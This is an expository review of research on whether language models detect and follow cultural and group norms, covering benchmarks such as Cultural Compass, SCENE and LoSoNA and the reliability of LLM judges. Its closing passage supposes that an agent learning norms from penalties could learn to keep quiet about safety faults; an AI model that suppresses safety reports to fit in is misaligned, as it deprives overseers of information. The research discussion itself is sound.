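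The models' reasons were also less varied than people's. Ten values, led by autonomy and care, made up 82% of the values that models mentioned, while people's ten most common values made up only 35% of theirs. Russo and colleagues report that the match with people improved by 64% when they told the model to consider a different set of values each time, chosen according to how often people raise them on that topic.

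Models can reach the same verdicts as people for different reasons, even when the human majority is clear. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), the three best models chose the same label as the human majority 88–89% of the time, and people agreed with one another about as often. But the models' moral grounds for those labels differed from people's, so their verdicts may differ on other cases.

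The studies treat minority views very differently:

| Study | Standard for the right answer | What happens to minority views |
|---|---|---|
| Strimling and colleagues | Average rating | They shift the average but are otherwise invisible |
| Rai and colleagues | Majority label, plus a comparison of all answers | The F1 scores ignore them, but the comparison includes them |
| Kostiuk and colleagues | Everything the panel advised or advised against | They count if a guest voiced them |
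| Chowdhury and colleagues | Agreement between two researchers | There are none on record |
| Abrams and colleagues | Expected answer, if it won or tied the vote | They disappear from the final test |
| Russo and colleagues | Share of people on each side | They count in full |

Who is in the minority matters as much as how large it is. Suppose eight of ten colleagues see no harm in jokes about foreign accents, and the two who object are the only ones with foreign accents. If the jokes were labeled by majority vote, they would not count as a violation, and a model trained on such labels would learn to classify them as acceptable despite the objections of the people they are about.

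Counting every objection as a violation would be no better. If each of ten raters independently objected by mistake to 5% of harmless remarks, about 40% of those remarks would draw at least one objection (1 − 0.95^10), and almost any conversation would appear to be full of violations.

A detector could avoid some of this by reporting how many people would probably object, and who they are, instead of only whether a norm was broken. The threshold for acting could then depend on the action. A forum might delete a comment only if nearly all its members would object, but privately warn the author if a third of them would.

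## Checking chatbots' own replies against cultural norms

A chatbot can break norms as well as judge them. It can give advice that leads a user to offend somebody, or be tactless towards the user. Cheng and colleagues designed Cultural Compass to detect both. It combines a scheme for describing norms with an automatic search for violations.

### Norms for people and norms for chatbots

The table shows how Cheng and colleagues labeled a Canadian norm against bringing up personal wealth, relationships or political affiliations uninvited, on each of the scheme's six dimensions.

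| Dimension | What it records | Canadian norm |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural context | The society or group that holds the norm | Canada |
| Situational context | Whether it holds generally or only in some situations | Personal conversations |
| Interactional context | Whether it applies between people, between a person and an AI, or both | Both |
| Domain of conduct | Whether it concerns behaviour, belief or language | Language |
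| Mode of articulation | Whether its wording describes a practice or prescribes one | Both |
| Basis of adherence | Whether people comply because of formal rules or informal pressure | Informal pressure |

The labels are not always clear-cut. For example, a Chilean norm allows people to arrive slightly late for social gatherings but not for business meetings. Cheng and colleagues label it as general, although it distinguishes between two situations.

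What counts as a violation depends on whether people are interacting with each other or with a chatbot. A chatbot needs to know the norms between people because users may act on its advice. For example, it should not tell a newcomer to Canada to ask colleagues what they earn. Norms for human-AI interaction govern the chatbot's own manner. Under the same Canadian norm, it should not ask the user about money unless the user has raised the subject. Many norms, such as tipping waiters, apply only between people, but a chatbot can still give bad advice about them.

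People may also want different things from a chatbot than from a person. Cheng and colleagues cite evidence that people relax expectations such as reciprocity with AI, and suggest that people may expect more deference from it. Yet existing collections of norms mainly cover behavior between people. Cultural Compass applies some of these norms to chatbots without evidence that users expect chatbots to follow them. If a norm is a shared expectation, some apparent violations in a chatbot's manner may not be violations.

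### One norm through the four steps

With an invented prompt and reply, the Canadian norm would go through the pipeline like this:

1. Cheng and colleagues create 40 prompts for the norm. They combine four purposes (getting a recommendation, a perspective, a piece of writing or an explanation) with five scenarios, and write each prompt with and without the country's name (4 × 5 × 2 = 40). In the scenarios, the user challenges or breaks the norm, needs advice that takes it into account, tempts the chatbot to break it, needs the chatbot to uphold it, or asks about something unrelated, as a control. One prompt might be "I'm having dinner with my new colleagues in Canada. What could I ask them?"
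2. The chatbot replies, "Ask them who they voted for. Who did you vote for, by the way?"
3. An LLM judge reads the prompt and a list of candidate norms, perhaps only those for Canada. It picks the relevant ones, first for interactions between people and then for the chatbot's manner. Here it picks the norm about private topics both times.
4. A second judge reads the selected norms and the reply. It decides whether the reply encourages, validates or justifies a violation by the user, and separately whether the chatbot's own words break a norm. Both answers are "True" here, because the chatbot recommends a question about politics and then asks one itself.

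If the user had proposed asking about votes and the chatbot had advised against it, the answer about the user's conduct would be "False". The judge returns only its verdict and the norms violated, without the reasoning behind the verdict.

### Violation rates by model and country

Cheng and colleagues took their norms from NormAd, a collection of etiquette from 75 countries, and collected the replies in May and June 2025.

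| Model | Norms among people, country not named | Norms among people, country named | Norms for the chatbot, country not named | Norms for the chatbot, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Naming the country made Gemini's advice better, as one would expect, but Claude's slightly worse. Small differences like Claude's may be noise, since the rates come from a single run with one reply per prompt. Cheng and colleagues also don't say whether the rates include the control prompts, which would make the rates look lower.

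The rates for prompts without a country are hard to interpret, because norms conflict. According to NormAd, a guest in Egypt should leave a little food on the plate to show appreciation for the host's hospitality. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) uses a Ukrainian norm from the same collection that guests should finish the meal and compliment the host. If a user asks whether to clear the plate but doesn't mention a country, a plain yes or no will break one of these norms, so the best reply would ask where the dinner is.

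All three models had lower violation rates for Western countries such as the United States, Britain, Sweden and New Zealand than for China and South Korea. The models may have learned Western etiquette better, or they may treat countries as more alike than they are. Eriksson and colleagues tested the second possibility on models as recent as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### What newer models do

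Newer models have replaced all three chatbots, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of Cultural Compass on the newer models. Other researchers have run related tests, but those tests count different things.

*CultureForest* (2026) contains 5,378 questions about everyday situations in 53 countries and regions, each based on three norms. In its hardest version, chatbots reply freely, and a small model trained for the purpose labels each reply by whether it satisfies, violates or is neutral towards each norm. A reply scores 100 if it satisfies every norm, −100 if it violates every norm, and −50 if it is neutral towards every norm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 57, Gemini 3.1 Pro 56 and GPT-5.2 51. Each chatbot's scores for its best and worst countries were more than 75 points apart.

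A score of 57 could come from about 29% neutral labels and no violations, or from about 21% violations and no neutral labels. The paper describes the replies as markedly conservative, which suggests that vagueness was the bigger problem. Cultural Compass would not penalise a vague reply, so a chatbot can get a low violation rate by saying little of use. Claude's low rates could have come from such replies.

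Liang and colleagues tested whether models notice false claims about who a norm applies to. They had GPT-5.5 write 5,671 such claims and asked 21 models to assess them. GPT-5.5 classed a response as harmful if the model accepted the error or added incorrect guidance. The share of responses classed as harmful was 32% for Claude Opus 4.7, 33% for GPT-5.4 and 51% for DeepSeek V3, the highest of all the models.

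| False claim | Harmful responses, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| A local norm binds everyone | 2–17% |
| A local norm belongs to a different country in the same region | 41–71% |
| A universal norm is one country's custom | 44–87% |

Models usually notice when a claim presents one country's custom, such as Chinese chopstick etiquette, as universal. They are much worse at noticing when a custom is attributed to the wrong country. Some of these responses may again be excusable because neighbouring countries share customs, and a claim that presents a universal norm as one country's custom may still be true of that country. The rates are also not comparable with those of Cultural Compass, because every claim tested here contained an error.

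### Errors in choosing the norm

In Cultural Compass, the second judge can check the reply only against norms the first judge selected, and the first judge sees the prompt but not the reply. Suppose a user asks what to pack for a visit to friends in Egypt, and the chatbot adds that a good guest always clears the plate. If the first judge selects only norms about clothing, the second judge will miss the bad advice.

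Errors at the two steps also compound. If the first judge selects the right norm 80% of the time and the second catches 80% of violations of the norms it receives, the pipeline catches only 64% of violations. Selecting too many norms leads to false alarms. With five norms on the list and a 3% chance of a false alarm on each, the second judge would flag about 14% of harmless replies (1 − 0.97^5), which is roughly GPT-4o's whole violation rate. The error rates in these examples are invented, and the real ones are unknown without a check against people.

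### A country is not a culture

Cheng and colleagues use countries as a practical proxy for cultures, although their scheme also allows for subcultures. Many Egyptians presumably finish all the food on their plates, so a verdict based on the national norm would be wrong for their guests.

In *CCBENCH*, Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026) criticise Cultural Compass for treating people as either belonging to a culture or not, when individuals follow some of its norms and reject others. They created 60 fictional users from six cultures, including Afghan, Māori and Vietnamese. Each user had 18 past conversations that hinted at which norms they followed and which they avoided, without stating their background. Chatbots then answered 52 real health questions for each user.

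With access to users' past conversations, GPT-5.2 accommodated a norm only 6.5% of the time when the user followed it, and respected a user's wish to avoid a norm 51.7% of the time. Without past conversations, the figures were 3.5% and 47.3%, so most of the apparent respect for people who avoid a norm came from generic answers that ignored the norm for everyone. Even when the prompt listed each user's norms, the accommodation rate for norms that users followed was only 22.2%.

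These scores also came from an LLM judge. On 50 replies, it agreed with two human annotators 64% and 62% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 74% of the time. Varadarajan and colleagues call the scoring a robust proxy for human judgement, which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

### How well LLM judges match people

Cheng and colleagues left validation of their judges to future work, so the best evidence comes from other studies. The closest comparison is in *The Culture Within* (2026), where people and two LLM judges decided whether replies fitted a documented norm. The judges agreed with people on about 86% of labels, with kappas of 0.72 and 0.73. People decided that 41% of the replies did not fit the norm, while the judges put the figure at about 51%. Judges this strict would make chatbots look worse than they are, but the sample had only 65 replies.

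*CURE* (2025) reports that a judge and people agreed on whether 400 replies were correct with a kappa of 0.79, almost as high as the 0.82 among the people. Of the 78 replies with the largest disagreements, 38% involved distinctions between subgroups and 32% conflicts between norms. A judge that works from a list of national norms is likely to have trouble with both.

Other judges are too lenient, though sometimes only on some aspects of a reply. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash gave average scores of 0.57 and 0.51 on two criteria where a human annotator gave 0.05. On another criterion, the model and the annotator agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.83.

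The reliability of LLM judges also varies between cultures. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared LLM judges' scores for AI-generated stories with ratings from representatives of five African communities. The correlations were 0.82 to 0.89 for the Luo but no higher than 0.33 for the AmaXhosa. The judges scored Xichangana stories 35 to 45 points too high, and two of them scored Kikuyu stories 14 to 16 points too low. If the judges in Cultural Compass are similarly uneven, the gap between Sweden and China may partly reflect the judges' errors rather than the chatbots'.

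*JuICE* (2026), which shares three researchers with Cultural Compass, sets judges a harder task. Native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 long replies, and judges had to find the same passages. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 of 0.51, and none found more than 48% of the errors that the speakers had marked. Judges often missed subtle errors, such as a story set in an Indonesian city that presents jasmine as a pleasant smell, though readers there associate it with funerals. The low score cannot be applied directly to Cultural Compass, because many of the errors were language mistakes rather than norm violations, and marking the exact words is harder than answering "True" or "False".

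*CultureForest* offers a simpler test of judgement. GPT-5.2 picked the appropriate behaviour from several options 92% of the time, but when it had to assess each option separately, it got the whole set right only 53% of the time. This drop is less serious than it looks, because one mistake makes the whole set wrong. With four options, a model that is right about each one 85% of the time will get all four right about 52% of the time (0.85^4). That 85% is close to the agreement found in *The Culture Within*.

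Some researchers check one LLM judge against another. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* uses GPT-5 mini as its detector, which scores an agent's last three rounds as 1 for a clear violation, 0.5 for an uncertain case, or 0 for no violation. Only a 1 counts as a violation. The researchers compared the detector with a more expensive judge, GPT-5.4 with detailed criteria, in three simulated environments. The two agreed on 81–89% of agents, with kappas of 0.61 to 0.75. The expensive judge confirmed 88–97% of the detector's flags, but the detector missed 20–24% of the violators that the expensive judge found.

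The researchers conclude that their violation rates are conservative. This is true only if the expensive judge is right, and they report no comparison with human labels. Both judges are OpenAI models, so they may well make the same mistakes.

### When a norm conflicts with a preference

Even a perfect judge of norms would not settle what a chatbot should advise. In an example from Borah and colleagues, a guest at a home in Japan prefers to keep their shoes on, although the host expects visitors to remove them. Cultural Compass would probably classify a reply that supports the guest as justifying a violation. But that reply might still be good advice, for example if the guest has an injured foot and the host would not mind.

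Borah and colleagues built a test called PACT from thousands of such conflicts. Each item describes a situation, a cultural norm and a preference, and the model must choose between following the norm and allowing the preference. In some items only one of the two people wants to depart from the norm, and in others both do. The team tested five small open models and GPT-5.4 mini.

The small Llama model allowed preferences most often, followed by GPT-5.4 mini. Mistral almost always followed the norm, even when both people would rather have ignored it. Models were more willing to allow preferences about identity, taste or health than those about habit or convenience. Country made more difference (7.8 percentage points) than age (1.0) or gender (0.7). Models allowed more freedom in Western and Latin American settings and followed the norm more often in most Asian and Middle Eastern ones. That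 may reflect real differences in how strict norms are, but the models could also be relying on stereotypes and denying people in some countries the flexibility they allow others.

Either choice in a PACT situation can be reasonable, so there is no answer key. For comparison, Borah and colleagues asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States what they would do and what would be socially appropriate. GPT-5.4 mini matched the majority's choice most often. But it and Llama, the two most permissive models in the main test, followed the norm more often than people did. Models were also poor at recognising which situations divide people. The highest correlation between the models' uncertainty and people's was 0.24.

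The forced choice leaves out what may be the best advice, such as asking the host about the shoes. GPT-4o also wrote the preferences, though annotators found 96% of a sample plausible.

People agreed least about situations in their own country, perhaps because they know more exceptions there and have a simpler picture of places they have never lived. This makes LLM judges harder to validate, because annotators from abroad could agree with one another and with the judge more often than local people do, yet know less about the norm.

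## Picking up unstated norms in a group chat

Cultural Compass can only detect violations of norms on its list, and many norms aren't on any list because they belong to one group of friends or colleagues. A chatbot that joins such a group has to infer the group's norms from the conversation and adjust its behaviour. Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether models can do this. In SCENE (May), the model joins a live chat with simulated members who react to its mistakes. In LoSoNA (June), the model reads a finished transcript and writes one reply.

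Both come from Humalike, a start-up that sells software to help AI agents fit into group chats. The launch post for one of its products, Norms, presents LoSoNA as in-house research. The company therefore benefits if ordinary models do badly on these tests, which is a reason to look closely at how the scores were produced.

### How SCENE builds a chat

Jacniacki and Bilski (2026), in *SCENE*, combine five ingredients in each scenario:

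| Ingredient | Options | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 13 | Exam results come out in a course chat |
| Norm | 14, in seven opposed pairs | Members answer bad news with a dark joke |
| Cue for the newcomer to act | 7 | Somebody addresses the newcomer by name |
| Sanction | 6 | Members parody the offending message |
| Precedent | 2 | Another member breaks the norm first and draws a sanction, or nobody does |

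A filter removes norms, cues and sanctions that do not suit the event. Jacniacki and Bilski report 21,952 valid combinations, which cannot be right, because the five ingredients give only 15,288 combinations (13 × 14 × 7 × 6 × 2) before filtering. The experiments used 200 combinations.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash writes each scenario in two stages. It first writes the setting and the members' public descriptions without access to the norm. It then receives the norm and writes the members' private instructions, but it cannot change the setting. If it had the norm from the start, it might describe the members as "a sarcastic bunch of economics students", and a model could guess the norm from that description without learning anything from the chat.

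Gemini 3 Flash also plays the three or four members. They are told to follow the norm and sanction anyone who breaks it, but never to state it. The model under test plays the newcomer and gets only the setting, the descriptions and the chat so far. Each time a member does something, the newcomer can send a message, react with an emoji or do nothing. A chat lasts at most eight rounds.

Members can sanction a breach by posting disapproving emoji, ignoring it, making an ironic remark, rebuking the offender directly, changing the subject or parodying the message.

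### Sympathy in the wrong chat

In one SCENE combination, students react to their exam results, and the hidden norm is to answer bad news with a dark one-liner instead of sympathy. In an invented example, Omar says he got 31% and has started looking at tents to live in. Nadia advises him to get one with room for two. Then Felix says he got 28%. The newcomer writes, "I'm so sorry, Felix. One exam doesn't define you." Nadia repeats the second sentence in alternating capitals. The newcomer then suggests that Omar look for a three-person tent.

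Nadia's advice demonstrated the norm, which the newcomer broke by offering sympathy. The capitals were the sanction for this, and the joke about the bigger tent was a repair. Lena's kindness to Priya at lunch would have violated the norm in this chat.

The same newcomer would have done well in a chat where members expect sympathy, even if it had ignored everything the others wrote. SCENE therefore uses pairs of opposed norms, so that a model with one fixed style will succeed under one norm of a pair and fail under the other. The pairs include dark humour and sympathy, short and detailed answers, formal and informal address, and defending people who are attacked or letting them answer for themselves.

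One of the published chats shows why this control matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro joined a team dealing with a billing fault, where the hidden norm was to mark every joke with an emoji or a similar sign. Gemini made no jokes, so it never broke the norm, but it may not have noticed it.

### Repairs and later breaches

After each chat, Gemini 3 Flash labels the demonstrations, breaches, sanctions and repairs. A repair can be an apology, a retraction, a change of tone or any other way of backing down. The first measure is

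repair rate = sanctions followed by a repair within three rounds / all sanctions

The second measure concerns learning from other members' behaviour. For every chat with at least one breach, Jacniacki and Bilski count the demonstrations before the newcomer's first breach and calculate

later breach rate = breaches after the first one / all actions after the first breach

In the exam chat, the newcomer saw one demonstration before it offered sympathy. If it broke the norm once more in its next six actions, its later breach rate would be 17%.

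They then calculate Spearman's correlation between the two numbers across all of a model's chats. This compares how the chats rank on each number and ranges from −1 to 1. A negative value means that the more demonstrations a model had seen before its first breach, the less often it tended to break the norm later on.

Each of six models took part in 1,000 chats, five for each of the 200 combinations.

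| Model | Repair rate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.3% | −0.334 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.7% | −0.243 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9% | −0.045 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.7% | −0.035 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.3% | −0.020 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 57.6% | 0.007 |

The correlations for Claude and Gemini are clearly negative. Those for the other four models, which Jacniacki and Bilski class as open-weight, are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Stronger models than any of these have since appeared.

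Claude did better than Mistral after first breaking the norm, but it was not much better at avoiding that first breach. Members sanctioned Claude in 547 of its 1,000 chats and Mistral in 573. Almost every chat with a breach contained a sanction, so the two models must have broken the norm at least once in a similar share of chats.

Models also repaired the breach more often when the sanction was a direct rebuke (80.4%) than when it was a parody (61.4%). Jacniacki and Bilski suggest that models often fail to recognise irony as criticism. But a direct rebuke also names the breach and may tell the newcomer what to do instead, so the norm is no longer really unstated, and a model that responds well may just be good at following instructions.

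Some of the repairs are doubtful too. In a published example, engineers discuss a software failure, and the hidden norm is to answer simple questions in one word or one line. Claude's 15-word explanation that the staging tests won't catch the fault counts as a breach. A colleague then says she will run another set of tests. The judge labels this a sanction on the grounds that she ignored Claude's long answer, although it could equally be a normal next step. Claude's next message counts as a repair because it is concise, but it is longer than the message that broke the norm.

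An apology can also count as a repair when the newcomer does not know what it did wrong. Relapse counts would help show whether it had learned the norm. The judge's instructions include counting relapses, but Jacniacki and Bilski do not report the counts.

Gemini 3 Flash wrote the chats, played the members and judged the outcome. One of the models it judged was Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model from the same family, and Jacniacki and Bilski acknowledge that the judge may have favoured it. Such a bias can't explain why Claude came first, but it could have widened Gemini's lead over the open models, the best of which, Gemma, is also made by Google. LLM judges can be unreliable even when they aren't judging related models, and the paper reports no systematic comparison with human labels.

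### Whether the correlation shows learning

The correlation could arise even if a model learned nothing from the demonstrations. Suppose a model has a fixed chance of breaking each norm, whatever the other members do. One norm suits its usual style fairly well and another does not. In both chats, a member demonstrates the norm before each of the model's messages. If the chats run long enough, the averages will be:

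| | Norm that suits the model | Norm that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that any one message breaks the norm | 20% | 50% |
| Demonstrations before the first breach | 5 | 2 |
| Later breach rate | 20% | 50% |

Seeing more demonstrations before the first breach goes with fewer later breaches, but only because a model that rarely breaks a norm takes longer to break it the first time and sees more demonstrations in the meantime. A model that talks less in some chats than in others could produce the same pattern. In the chats where it talks less, it would see more demonstrations before its first breach, and its later breach rate would also be lower if doing nothing counts as an action.

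This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. All six models have habits that suit some norms better than others, so this effect should have pushed all six correlations below zero, yet four are close to zero. Claude and Gemini may therefore have learned something that the others did not. Or the other four may usually have broken the norm so early that the number of demonstrations they saw hardly varied, which would hide any correlation. The paper does not report how many demonstrations each model saw.

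The measure could also understate learning because it leaves out every chat without a breach, about 45% of Claude's. In some of those, Claude may have seen how the others behaved and copied them from the start.

A better test would randomly vary how many demonstrations occur before the newcomer first speaks. SCENE already has a similar variable. In about half of the combinations, a member is supposed to break the norm and draw a sanction before the newcomer's first action. Jacniacki and Bilski don't compare these chats with the rest. Their audit also found a breach by a simulated member in only 2.1% of all chats. Unless the audit didn't count the planned breaches, almost none of them happened.

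Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, ran a more controlled experiment, using a game instead of a chat. Fifteen OpenAI models played members of two arbitrarily named groups and decided how many points to keep and how many to give to others. Each model first read a record of earlier rounds, which Chen could script. If the record showed members treating both groups equally, the models favoured neither group. If it showed their own group favouring the other group, the models also favoured the other group. This held for all fifteen models. With records of real play, the models generally favoured their own group more as the record got longer.

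Chen's results show that models can adopt a norm from the behaviour they observe. But the record listed every gift with the giver's group beside it, so the evidence was much easier to find than it would be in a chat. The format mattered a lot for some of the smaller models. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, the effect of the record on GPT-4.1 mini fell from 3.8 points out of 10 to about zero. A norm may be even harder to pick up when the chat is mostly about something else, such as exams or software faults.

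### Habits that override the group's norm

The opposed pairs show which norms models find easy to follow. These are average rates of compliance across the six models:

| Norm that models follow more easily | Compliance | Opposite norm | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal address | 0.993 | Formal address | 0.643 |
| Written replies | 0.971 | Emoji reactions only | 0.826 |
| Detailed answers | 0.913 | Short answers | 0.817 |

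Chatbots usually answer one person's questions fully, and this habit carries over into group chats. If a colleague shares useful notes and everyone else responds with a thumbs-up, a model is too likely to write a message about the notes. Models also gave overlong answers even though their prompt told them to keep messages short.

In another published chat, friends were planning a trip, and the norm was again to give short answers. Llama 3.3 kept posting long messages about the layout of a cabin, the drive and the board games. The judge counted four sanctions and no repairs.

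The gap between formal and informal address is the largest, and it appeared in every model, ranging from 27 to 44 percentage points. Jacniacki and Bilski attribute it to a general tendency towards casual language. The design may also contribute, because the published chats identify members by their first names, and the setting is the same whether or not the hidden norm requires titles. A model that calls a colleague Marisol is following a visible cue, even if it breaks the norm. The informal norm is also easier to follow, because a message that mentions nobody's name or title can hardly be too formal.

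An operator who knew the norm in advance could easily fix mistakes like these by adding a line to the prompt, such as an instruction to use titles. It is harder to get a model to work out from the chat when its usual manner is wrong.

### One reply to a fixed transcript

LoSoNA tests this with fixed transcripts instead of simulated members, who may fail to play their parts. Every model gets the same transcripts, which average about 27 messages, and in each one members demonstrate an unstated norm two or three times. The last message gives the model an occasion to follow or break the norm, and the model writes one reply. The test ends there, without sanctions or a second chance.

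In one transcript, members of a software team ask one another basic questions. Each time, a colleague names the document that contains the answer but doesn't give the answer. Finally, Javi asks which category to use for an education allowance. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the norm by replying that the HR wiki had the details, while Qwen broke it by naming a category. The published part of the chat doesn't support either reply, so both models may have made up their answers. The scoring depends only on whether the reply follows the norm.

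The benchmark has 38 such scenarios, covering 22 norms. Humalike's team wanted norms that conflict with a chatbot's usual behaviour, such as withholding sympathy or answering good news without enthusiasm. They screened the scenarios with an earlier Gemini model and kept those in which it tended to break the norm when shown no demonstrations. Low scores therefore partly reflect how the team chose the scenarios.

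Each model answered under four conditions:

- The plain prompt contained only the chat and an instruction to write the next message.
- The latest-message prompt told the model to reply only to the last message and use the earlier ones for background.
- The style prompt also drew attention to the chat's tone, relationships and "local habits".
- The norm prompt mentioned that there might be "a repeated local pattern or norm" in the conversation, without naming it.

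The models wrote three replies per scenario in each condition, and a scenario counts as correct if most of the replies followed the norm.

| Model | Plain | Latest message | Style | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 47.4% | 47.4% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 44.7% | 44.7% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 31.6% | 34.2% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 26.3% | 26.3% | 36.8% |
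| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.9% | 31.6% | 28.9% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.1% | 21.1% | 21.1% | 31.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 31.6% | 34.2% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 23.7% | 26.3% | 21.1% | 23.7% |

With the plain prompt, every model followed the norm in fewer than half of the scenarios. The norm prompt raised Gemini's score by 47 points and Claude Fable 5's by 34, far more than chance would explain. The other changes were small. Claude Opus 4.8 followed the norm in four more scenarios, GPT-5.5 in one more and Mistral in four fewer, with each scenario worth 2.6 points.

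Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded the replies. In a sample of 100, it accepted 29 and a human checker accepted 38, so the true scores may be somewhat higher. Grading by Claude Opus 4.8 produced the same overall pattern.

### Failing to notice and failing to act

A model may break an unstated norm because it didn't detect the norm, or because it detected the norm but did not act on it. The first problem requires making the model better at detecting norms, or at least getting it to look for them, while the second requires tying its behavior more closely to what it infers.

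Models can fail to act on information they have. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, had language models play rock, paper, scissors 100 times against an opponent that always made the same move. Llama 2 70B Chat, an old model, predicted that move correctly 92% of the time. On a scale where random play averages 0 points per round and perfect play 1, it would have averaged about 0.88 if it had played the winning reply to each of its predictions, but it averaged about 0.14.

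A newer model gives similar results on stories about people. In one story from *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till, unaware that the crisps are mouldy. On stories like this, GPT-5 was right 98.5% of the time about what the person knew, but only 64.4% of the time about what the person would do next, such as pay or report the mould, and only 40.0% of the time about whether the person had acted reasonably.

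Gu and colleagues also found that reminding Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about what the person knew raised its accuracy on what the person would do from 67.0% to 96.9%. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state raised it only to 68.9%. The model could evidently work out what the person knew but did not use that to predict the person's behavior until the prompt reminded it.

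LoSoNA's norm prompt is different because Gemini and Claude Fable 5 still had to find the norm in the transcript. They usually did, so both can work out most of these norms from two or three examples. Their low scores with the plain prompt were therefore not due to a lack of ability.

It is harder to tell whether the models had noticed the norm before the hint. Both scored the same with the style prompt, which mentioned local habits, as with the latest-message prompt, and improved only when the prompt raised the possibility of a repeated pattern. If they had already noticed the pattern and only needed encouragement to fit in, the style prompt should have helped too. This suggests that they usually missed the norm because they were not looking for one. The evidence is not conclusive, since the models may also have taken the word "norm" to mean that they should follow the pattern.

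In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) report that a reminder raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in predicting behaviour in stories like Mary's from 28.9% to 63.2%. They caution that such an improvement shows a model can do better than it normally does, but does not prove that it already had all the knowledge it needed.

The prompts show even less about the other six models, which may have looked for a pattern and found none, or found one and still replied in their usual way. Humalike's team also tried a more explicit prompt, which told models to find earlier messages like the last one and imitate the replies to them. Scores with prompts of this kind can come close to 100%, so for at least some models, writing a suitable reply is not the main obstacle.

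A model might also notice a norm and have good reason to ignore it. One of LoSoNA's norms is to state assessments without hedging. A model that is unsure whether a software fix will work should say so even if its colleagues never hedge, but the benchmark would count that answer as a failure.

The simplest way to tell the two failures apart is to ask the model, after it has replied, how people in the group usually respond in such situations. If it correctly describes a norm it has just broken, it probably failed to act on what it noticed, although the question itself might have prompted it to look. A better method is to record the model's beliefs throughout the conversation, as Li and colleagues do with invented norms. Even then, a wrong answer would not prove that the model had missed the norm. According to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), people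 often follow norms they cannot put into words, and the same may be true of models.

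## Learning invented norms from other agents' behaviour and penalties

A model can guess familiar norms from small hints, even in a test like SCENE that uses pairs of opposed norms. Some researchers therefore invent norms that are too arbitrary to guess. In one experiment, every message has to begin with the made-up word "gramblix". In another, visitors to a simulated café may move only on even-numbered turns. A model can't recall from its training data that a group has such a norm, because the group did not exist before the experiment.

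### Silly rules

Researchers call these norms silly rules, a term from *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018). Other people benefit directly when someone obeys an important rule, such as a speed limit, but gain nothing material when someone obeys a silly rule, such as a dress code. The group may still care just as deeply about the silly rule.

The Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, have many silly rules about arrows. The men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing them. They smoke every part over a fire, even the feathers, and use only dark feathers. On nine trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine. Ethnographers saw no practical reason for much of this, but the others mock one man who makes longer arrows with bright feathers. An AI system that learned arrow-making from the Awá and kept only the steps that help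 an arrow fly would break their norms.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest why groups have such rules. Members benefit from important rules only if enough of the others will punish violations, and nobody knows beforehand who will. In their mathematical model, each member estimates this from experience:

chance that a bystander will punish = punishers seen / (punishers seen + non-punishers seen)

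The counts of punishers and non-punishers both start above zero to represent the member's initial belief. A member who starts with two of each and then meets six punishers estimates an 8/10 chance that another member will punish a violation. Silly rules add encounters in which members can see who punishes, and they lose nothing if nobody does.

In simulations with 100 members per group, groups with many silly rules were more likely to survive when members wrongly doubted that others would punish violations. They also broke up faster when too few members really were willing to punish. This held only if enforcing silly rules was a small burden, and when the burden was larger, the groups with the most silly rules collapsed quickly. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extended the idea to agents that learn by trial and error, and found that silly rules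 help them learn to comply and to enforce.

### Whether AI systems need to learn norms for themselves

*Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, argues that AI agents need normative competence. It defines this as the ability to detect sanctions, work out which behaviour drew them, and adjust later behaviour.

Hadfield and colleagues argue that instructions always leave gaps, because nobody can foresee every situation. People fill the gaps with the norms and laws around them, but these have gaps too, and they differ between groups and change over time. Suppose an AI agent chooses suppliers for a shop, and one supplier's salesperson sends emails that insult a racial group or a political party. Some communities would expect the agent to drop the supplier only for the racial insult, some for either insult,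 and some for neither. Hadfield and colleagues conclude that no set of norms written in advance will be enough, so the agent has to be able to work out the norms of the community it is in. *Alignment is social* (Hadfield, 2025) makes the same point about static documents such as constitutions.

The strongest objection to having a system learn norms from penalties is that developers can tell it the norms. A shop owner who wants to drop suppliers that insult people can say so in one line. People can also read a written norm, object to it and correct it, which is much harder with a norm that a model has inferred from penalties and never stated. Telling the system the norms is also safer when a group has bad ones. If colleagues mock anyone who reports a safety fault, a new agent that learns from penalties will learn to keep quiet.

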